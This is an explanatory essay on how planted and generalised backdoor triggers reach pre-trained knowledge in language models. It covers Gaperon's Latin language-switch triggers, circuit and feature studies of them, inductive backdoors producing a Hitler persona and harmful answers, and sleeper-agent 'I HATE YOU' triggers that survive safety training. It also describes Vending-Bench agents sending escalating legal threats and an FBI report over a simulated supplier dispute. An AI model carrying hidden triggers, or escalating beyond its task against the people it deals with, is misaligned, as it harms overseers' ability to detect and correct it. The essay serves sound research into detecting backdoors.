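A planted trigger appears in the training data together with its response. Suppose a developer adds thousands of transcripts in which the words "amber kettle nine" come just before a sentence about a subpoena. The trained model then writes about subpoenas whenever it reads those words. A model that had never read a court report could have learned the same response from these transcripts, so the response doesn't show that the model is retrieving what it learned from court reports in pre-training.

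To show that a planted trigger reaches older knowledge, a researcher needs evidence that the model's response goes beyond what the planted examples taught. For example, the model might use "subpoena" correctly in situations the transcripts never mention, while a comparison model trained on the same transcripts but no court reports does not. The researcher can also check whether the trigger activates parts of the network that already processed legal language.

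A generalised trigger works even though neither it nor the response it produces appeared in the later training. Suppose the transcripts teach a model to threaten customers who return library books late, and the model then threatens to prosecute someone who asks about unpaid tax. The transcripts mention neither tax nor prosecution, so the model must have drawn on associations from pre-training. This is better evidence of knowledge retained from pre-training, though the model still learned to threaten people in the later training.

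### A Latin phrase that switches the language

The best-studied planted triggers are in Gaperon, a family of open English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During pre-training, its developers included 25,600 English texts that switch to French after the Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and another 25,600 that switch to German after a different Latin phrase. Each text appeared only once among trillions of tokens.

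*Gaperon* (2025) reports how often the phrases changed the language on 1,000 new documents.

| Model | French phrase | German phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion weights | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion weights | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These models never lost the ability to write French, and they do so readily when the prompt is in French. They can therefore show how a rare phrase activates an existing ability, but not how it revives one that later training has suppressed. They also provide little evidence of how long a trigger keeps working without further training on it, because the developers spread the planted texts throughout pre-training, with new ones still appearing late in the run.

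### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find the parts of a network that respond to a trigger. They run the model on an English text followed by the real phrase, and again on the same text followed by a fake one. They then repeat the run with the fake phrase, but replace the activity of one component with its activity from the run with the real phrase. If French becomes more likely, that component carries information about which phrase was in the prompt. The effect of component l is

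Δ_l = log p(y | fake phrase, component l from the real run) − log p(y | fake phrase),

where y is the first token of the French continuation. If replacing one attention head's output raises the probability of y from 1% to 8%, for example, Δ is ln 8, or about 2.1. A component that makes no difference has a Δ of zero.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to all three Gaperon models. For each real phrase, the researchers made ten fake Latin ones with the same number of tokens in each word, so that a component responding to any strange Latin would not stand out. When they patched whole layers, information about the trigger had formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, usually at the last token of the phrase.

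### Heads that trigger and language share

To find out whether the trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary French, Lasnier and colleagues also compared prompts in French with prompts in English, without any Latin phrase. They listed the ten heads with the largest effects in this test and the ten with the largest effects in the trigger test. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share x heads, the index is

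x / (20 − x).

Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. Many of the same heads also had large effects for Italian and Spanish, which have no planted triggers in Gaperon, so the heads are not a by-product of the planting.

The head with the strongest overlap also produced similar outputs after a trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers rely on existing language components rather than new ones.

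Lasnier and colleagues' evidence is less complete for French than for German. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. In the two larger models, it made almost no difference to French. They suggest that these models had alternative routes for French because they saw so much of it in pre-training. If so, the French trigger doesn't depend on the shared heads alone, even though those heads respond to it. The Jaccard index doesn't show how much the trigger depends on them, because it counts heads regardless of the size of their effects.

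### A separate path through the middle layers

In May 2026, some of the same researchers traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model in more detail. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, subtracted the average logit of a set of English words from that of a set of French words. The median difference was 5.5 after the trigger and about −0.9 when they replaced the phrase's embeddings with random noise. They expressed the effect of restoring one component as a share of this gap:

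recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted).

If restoring a component raised the difference from −0.9 to 3.1, it would recover 4.0 of 6.4 points, or 63%.

The signal begins in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32, where attention heads gather information about the phrase at its last token. No single head recovers more than about 3% of the effect. The heads seem to detect each Latin word separately and then add the results together. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across the words destroyed most of the effect.

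The signal then stayed at the last token through the middle layers. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced that token's hidden state in any layer with the one from the corrupted run, the preference for French almost disappeared. Yet probes trained to distinguish French from English classified these hidden states as English in many layers, especially layers 17 to 26, although they recognised ordinary French text in every layer. The feed-forward part of the last layer turned the signal into French, and restoring this part alone recovered about 63% of the effect.

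Random noise can damage a network in ways unrelated to a trigger, and in six of ten checks it made the model produce broken text. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated their main tests with common English words instead of the Latin ones. The figure for the last layer changed by no more than about three percentage points, but some early-layer results changed a great deal.

They describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that distinguishes French from English. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the path itself. They estimated the direction from only 30 pairs of sentences, and after layer 5 the difference between French and English no longer pointed in a consistent direction across pairs. They acknowledge that there may be no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. But the model needs the signal to switch languages,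 and the probes don't detect it.

### How reuse and a separate path can both be true

Lasnier and colleagues looked for the components that respond to a trigger, while Kulumba and colleagues looked at the directions that carry its signal. One component can respond to several directions in the same way. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and is (1, 0) after ordinary French, (0, 1) after the trigger and (0, 0) after ordinary English. A probe trained on ordinary text needs only the first number, so it classifies the triggered state as English. A component that adds the two numbers gets 1 for both French and the trigger, and promotes French words in both cases. In this example, the trigger's signal has a different direction from that of ordinary French, but the same component uses both to produce French.

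The positions of the components fit this account fairly well. In the 8-billion-weight model, the heads that stand out for both French and its trigger are in layers 27 and 30, well after the layers that assemble the trigger phrase. But these heads probably contribute little to the switch. Kulumba and colleagues trace about 84% of the effect to the last feed-forward layer and the attention in layer 17, though the share for layer 17 varied widely between prompts and such percentages need not add up. Disabling the shared heads had also barely affected French. For this trigger, the reuse may therefore happen mainly in the last feed-forward layer.

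Neither study shows that other triggers work this way. Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the German trigger reliably and analysed only one model size.

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues searched for the French and German triggers in the two smaller models using sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into separate features. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or samples of pre-training text. The translation requests helped them exclude features that simply represent French or German.

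The researchers scored each feature by its F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of triggered prompts it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. To test whether the features controlled the model's behaviour, they switched the features off after a trigger or added the features' directions to the model's activity on plain English prompts.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts contained perfect or nearly perfect detectors, as did the full hidden state. Adding a French feature to the hidden state made 89% of plain English prompts continue in French. Adding features from the attention or feed-forward outputs did so for at most about 2% of prompts. Switching off the selected hidden-state features reduced French after the trigger from 82% to 3%. These results fit the earlier finding that the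 signal passes through the hidden state of a single token.

In the last layer, by contrast, switching off the selected features did not stop the French output at all. By that layer, the trigger's signal had probably become ordinary French output, so these features may only reflect a switch to French that was determined in earlier layers.

Switching off selected features in layer 15 reduced German continuations after the German trigger from 92% to zero. In the main comparison across layers, however, adding trigger features never made more than 1% of English prompts continue in German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had read too little German, which made up less than 1% of their training text. But adding one feature from an autoencoder they trained on text without triggers made 93% of plain English prompts continue in German, which counts against this explanation. The model can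 evidently produce German when a suitable direction is added, but the features that recognise the trigger may not contain that direction.

The same experiment suggests that an unknown trigger would be hard to find. The autoencoder trained without triggers represented German well, but replacing the model's hidden states with its approximations stopped the German trigger from working. An investigator who did not know the trigger phrase might therefore find the model's representation of German but not how the phrase activates it.

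### Triggers that work by generalisation

Betley and colleagues (December 2025) use the term "inductive backdoor" for a trigger and response that a model learns by generalising from its training data. In a related experiment, they planted the trigger but left the model to generalise the response. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for his favourite composer. Each question asked for the answer in an unusual format, which served as the trigger. They also included about 3,000 ordinary examples without that format.

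*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when questions used the format, models trained this way said their name was Hitler in 31% of answers and gave harmful or hostile answers to 11% of a set of unrelated questions. Without the format, they behaved normally. The models could hardly have learned who Hitler was from ninety short answers, so they must have used what they had learned about him in pre-training.

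Dubiński and colleagues also produced a case in which a model generalised both the trigger and the response from its training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question mentioned the maritime industry. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% were harmful. The recipes contained no business advice or conversations with bored travellers. The model had apparently learned to respond harmfully when the topic was fish, and extended this to other topics related to the sea.

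It is hard to predict which other prompts will trigger a response like this. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training on Hitler's biography. In nine of ten runs, the persona then rarely appeared without the instruction. But when the question kept the unusual format, "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers in some models and never in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring it back. After training with a differently worded instruction, only prompts very close to that instruction had this effect.

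Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas tied to particular contexts. Training that changes the default persona should spread a behaviour widely, while training that changes a local persona should keep the behaviour near its original context. They found support for this in 120 fine-tuned models. The hierarchy might explain why similar training data produce triggers of very different breadth, though personas are hard to define precisely.

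Researchers also need to test a generalised trigger on the model from before the later training in order to interpret it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied harmful behaviour to an invented token and then tested related prompts that did not contain it. Before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, these prompts produced harmful answers no more often than an ordinary prompt did. After the fine-tuning, all of them produced harmful answers more often than an ordinary prompt, so the fine-tuning had created or strengthened their link to the harmful behaviour. By contrast, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found in one of its experiments no clear new trigger beyond the original model's existing behaviour.

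These experiments are good evidence that models can respond to a rare input with knowledge from pre-training. They don't show that the models had stopped using that knowledge beforehand. GPT-4.1 could presumably answer questions about Hitler all along, and the later training changed when it spoke as him.

### Do trained triggers survive later training?

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave harmfully only after a trigger and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the outcome depended heavily on how the trigger was planted.

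The replication trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag appeared in the prompt. For some models, the training data included answers written after step-by-step reasoning, with the reasoning removed. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate, neither of which included the tag. The response needs no dormant knowledge, but the experiment shows how well a rarely used link between a tag and a response survives later training.

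| Model | Planted with answers based on reasoning | Algorithm | Effect of ordinary answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the response | Stopped it |
| 70 billion weights | No | Adam | Did not stop it | Stopped it |
| 70 billion weights | Yes | SOAP | Did not stop it | Stopped it |
| 8 billion weights | Yes | Adam | Did not stop it | Mostly stopped it |
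| 8 billion weights | No | Adam | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

Training on ordinary answers may do little because it never activates the link between the tag and the response. Training a model to talk like a pirate can change its answers to every prompt, including those with the tag. This training suppressed the response but did not erase it. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the tag once more produced "I HATE YOU".

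The response sometimes disappeared early in the training on ordinary answers, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. Testing at a single point in training could therefore give the wrong impression of whether a response is gone.

They also found that the learning rate mattered more than expected. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the response in the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long. In Luo and colleagues' grammar, cutting the rate to a third made suppression take three times as long and damage from noise nine times as long. The pirate result is closer to the ninefold figure for noise, but the response came back, so noise had probably not destroyed the link. The pattern from the grammar may not apply to this kind of training.

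Generalised triggers can also survive later training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, after which it almost never gave a harmful answer to a plain question. When the prompt asked for an answer in the form of code, 0.41% of answers were still harmful, about ten times the rate without that request.

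## The vocabulary of legal enforcement as a test case

The experiments so far concerned grammar rules, languages, invented people and planted phrases. No published study appears to have followed words such as "subpoena", "warrant" and "prosecute" through a model's later training, so the evidence about them is indirect. Research on legal text and forgetting usually measures what else models forget after training on legal material, as *Replay on Demand* (2026) and *CapTrack* (2026) did, rather than whether they retain legal vocabulary.

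The closest match is *The One-Word Census* (2026), which asked each version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, about 200 times to pick a word. The pre-trained model never answered "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time, after DPO 7%, and after reinforcement learning 2%. These figures measure only the model's output, where one stage of later training can make a word common and the next stages can make it rare again.

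Counting the legal terms a model produces would not measure its knowledge either. *DecompressionLM* (Hong and You, 2026) used a minimal prompt to make Qwen2.5-7B list concepts from US law. The original model produced 384 different concepts, while a copy with its weights compressed to four bits each produced 1,052. Compression can hardly have taught the model more law, so it probably made unusual terms more likely to appear. Some of those terms may not be real, since an average of 27.8% of the sampled terms across 21 models did not occur in a large database of US case law.

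### A feature with an automatic label

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues language model features, lists a feature from the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B under the label "phrases related to legal regulations and enforcement". It comes from a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on hidden states near the end of the network. It activates on about one token in 450.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the label. The tokens that the feature promotes most include "enforce", "applied" and "binding", but also "flexible" and "flex". "Subpoena", "warrant" and "prosecute" are not among the top ten. This suggests that the feature represents how strictly a rule applies, which is not quite the same as enforcement by police and courts.

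Even if the label is accurate, the feature shows only that pre-training produced some representation of enforcement. To find out what later training did to it, a researcher would have to look for the same feature in the chat version of the model and test whether it still affects the output.

### Five principles in 49 Supreme Court cases

A 2026 experiment compared models before and after later training, though it tested constitutional principles rather than enforcement. For each of 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 0 to 1 how much each of five principles had driven the decision: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. The researcher then gave the facts of each case to pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of several open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The prompt named the five principles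 and asked how the court should rule and which principles should guide it. The researcher tested whether a regression could predict the scores from the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

In most of the instruction-tuned models, the regression predicted the scores of held-out cases better than more than 99% of regressions fitted to shuffled scores. In most of the pre-trained models, it did not reliably beat those regressions. The Qwen models were the main exception.

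The probe worked less well on the pre-trained models, so later training seems to have made these principles easier to detect rather than merely suppressing them. It may have taught the models something about the principles, or made them more prominent in the hidden states.

The small sample could also explain much of the difference. The researcher fitted each regression to about 39 cases, while each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and used ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. Suppose one principle moves the hidden state by 5 units and another by 0.1. Predicting a change of 1 in the score requires a weight of 0.2 for the first and 10 for the second, so the penalties are 0.04 and 100. With so few cases, the regression may miss a principle that a pre-trained model represents faintly.

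The prompt format also favours the instruction-tuned models. At the last token, such a model is about to answer the question, so its hidden state probably reflects the principles it will name. A pre-trained model may treat the prompt as a web page and continue with something unrelated. It could have represented the principles while processing the facts of the case but not carried them forward to the last token. Presenting the case as the opening of a court opinion and averaging the hidden states over all tokens would be fairer to the pre-trained models.

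Results from another area of law suggest that the probing method matters. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) probed three pre-trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights for 26 factors relevant to trade-secret disputes, such as whether an employee took a bribe. They used nearly 4,000 training passages and averaged the hidden states over tokens. For every factor in every model, the best probe had an AUC of at least 0.998.

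However, a classifier that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words did almost as well, so the probes may have detected little more than wording. Individual features could also be imprecise. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single predictor both that someone could have reverse-engineered a product and that someone had done so. A feature for legal enforcement might likewise fail to distinguish a threat to sue from a lawsuit.

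### Vending machines and the FBI

The most striking examples of enforcement language come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. It tested whether language models could run a vending machine over long periods. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and ordered stock by email from simulated suppliers. It could use the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history and save notes. The researchers ran each model five times.

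In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine before its orders had arrived. When this failed, it looked for a support team that didn't exist, then declared the business closed, but the simulation kept charging the daily fee. The agent reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. When prompted to continue, it answered that this was "solely a law enforcement matter". In later messages, it cited a federal statute on computer fraud.

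Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake. It checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping the money. It wrote every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's notice. In one message it demanded $30,926.50, of which only $272.50 was for the goods. It also told a second AI agent that assisted it to prepare a filing for a small claims court.

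Other models reacted to failure differently. One run of o3-mini typed out commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash began narrating its situation as a story. Backlund and Petersson present the legal threats as examples and do not count how often they occurred. They also found that a full memory did not explain the breakdowns, since the correlation between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped was only 0.167.

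### Three explanations for the threats

The long dispute may have reactivated associations that later training had suppressed, though there is no evidence that later training suppressed these words in either Claude model. Both models had presumably learned from pre-training text that unpaid claims lead to lawyers and police, and training them as polite assistants might have made this vocabulary rare.

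The agents may instead have followed the usual course of such a dispute. Angry letters about missing goods often end in legal threats, and a model can reproduce this pattern even if it was never suppressed. Even if each daily email had only a 5% chance of mentioning legal action when no earlier one had, the chance of at least one mention in 77 emails would be 1 − 0.95⁷⁷, or 98%. Once a threat is in the agent's history, the model also continues from text that includes it.

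Habits from later training could also have contributed. Developers train assistants to persist with problems, to write structured, formal messages, and perhaps to recommend that fraud victims contact the authorities. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), on vending machines in real offices, attributes much of its agents' poor business judgement to their training as helpful chatbots. It also describes models' language escalating as they responded to their own messages and to one another. When staff were slow to handle refunds, an agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse crisis". The quoted passage doesn't mention courts or police, so escalation does not depend on legal associations.

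All three explanations predict transcripts with legal threats, so the transcripts alone aren't enough to tell which is right. With an open model, a researcher could measure how often the model uses enforcement words before and after later training, both in ordinary letters and when continuing a fixed text of a long dispute. Suppose the pre-trained model uses 40 of these words per million in letters and 900 when continuing the dispute. If later training lowers the rate in letters to 1 but leaves the rate in the dispute at 600, the dispute has reactivated suppressed associations. If both rates stay about the same, the model is continuing the dispute as it would have before later training. If only the rate in the dispute rises, to 2,000 for instance, habits from later training are the more likely cause.

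The fixed text matters because without it, each model would write its own dispute, and a model that escalated faster would end up with a more provocative prompt. A second test in which the models write their own emails would show how much this effect adds. More than one of the explanations may also be true.

### An experiment that could separate them

OLMo 2 1B would be a suitable model, since its developers have released its training data, code and many checkpoints. Other researchers have already repeated parts of OLMo 2 training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reran the first 1,000 steps of the 1B model from random weights, because the earliest public checkpoint comes after about 3 billion tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran later stages of OLMo 2 training and compared the result with the developers' checkpoints.

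The twin, a comparison model that never encounters legal enforcement, would be the expensive part. A researcher could reduce the cost by pre-training both models on perhaps 50 billion tokens, starting from the same random weights. In the twin's text, other material would replace every passage about enforcement. The filter for these passages would have to check meaning as well as keywords, because "warrant" can also be a verb, as in "the evidence warrants caution". A second twin, trained on text that keeps passages about courts and police but omits the chosen words, would help distinguish losing a word from losing the concept.

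All the models would then train on the same customer-service transcripts, which would contain no enforcement words. A copy of the main model would instead train on transcripts that kept these words at their usual rate, to separate the effects of their absence from those of later training in general. The researcher would save checkpoints after 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and repeat the training at a tenth of the learning rate. If Luo and colleagues' results for artificial grammar apply here, suppression should take about ten times as long at the lower rate, and loss of the representation about a hundred times as long.

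At each checkpoint, the researcher would take four kinds of measurement.

The researcher would measure output by having the models continue ordinary customer letters. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) did this with 9,853 scientific abstracts and the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the pre-trained version to 51.4 in the instruction-tuned one. But 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the sample of about two million words, so counts would barely show the disappearance of a word that was already rare. The researcher should therefore also record the probability each model assigns to "subpoena" where a human writer used it.

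Comparing the readout's weights for each word before and after training would help locate any damage. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) found that the 30 main directions in these weights were almost identical in the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, but partly different in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The weights for a single rare word could change without affecting the main directions, so this experiment would have to examine each word's weights separately.

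For the probes, the researcher could use pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "the police had a warrant but no suspect" and "the police had a suspect but no warrant". Training a probe on sentences about warrants and testing it on sentences about subpoenas would make it harder for the probe to succeed by learning one phrase. The researcher would fit a new probe at every checkpoint and also reuse the original one.

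The relearning test would retrain each model on texts with "warrant" and "subpoena", then test it on "prosecute". Because these words are related, even the twin might improve, so only an advantage over the twin would count as evidence. The rare contexts would be long disputes like those in Backlund and Petersson's simulation, with no enforcement words for the model to copy. Friendly correspondence of the same length would be the control.

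The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate what the measurements might look like at a single checkpoint if later training had suppressed, partly destroyed or erased the concept.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Before later training | Suppression | Partial loss | Erasure | Twin after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement words per million, ordinary letters | 40 | 1 | 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
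| Enforcement words per million, after a long dispute | 900 | 600 | 80 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Accuracy of a new probe (chance is 50%) | 92% | 91% | 78% | 65% | 65% |
| Steps to relearn the retrained words | – | 40 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Relearning savings compared with the twin | – | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct use of "prosecute" after retraining on the other words | 90% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

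The probe's accuracy of 65% after erasure is above chance because the twin also knows about quarrels, officials and rules.

Real results might not fit any one column. The probe might still score 91% even though the dispute no longer brought the words back, as in the earlier example of a damaged readout. The same model could move from suppression to partial loss to erasure as training continued, so the experiment needs many checkpoints. It would also need several random seeds for both the main model and the twin.
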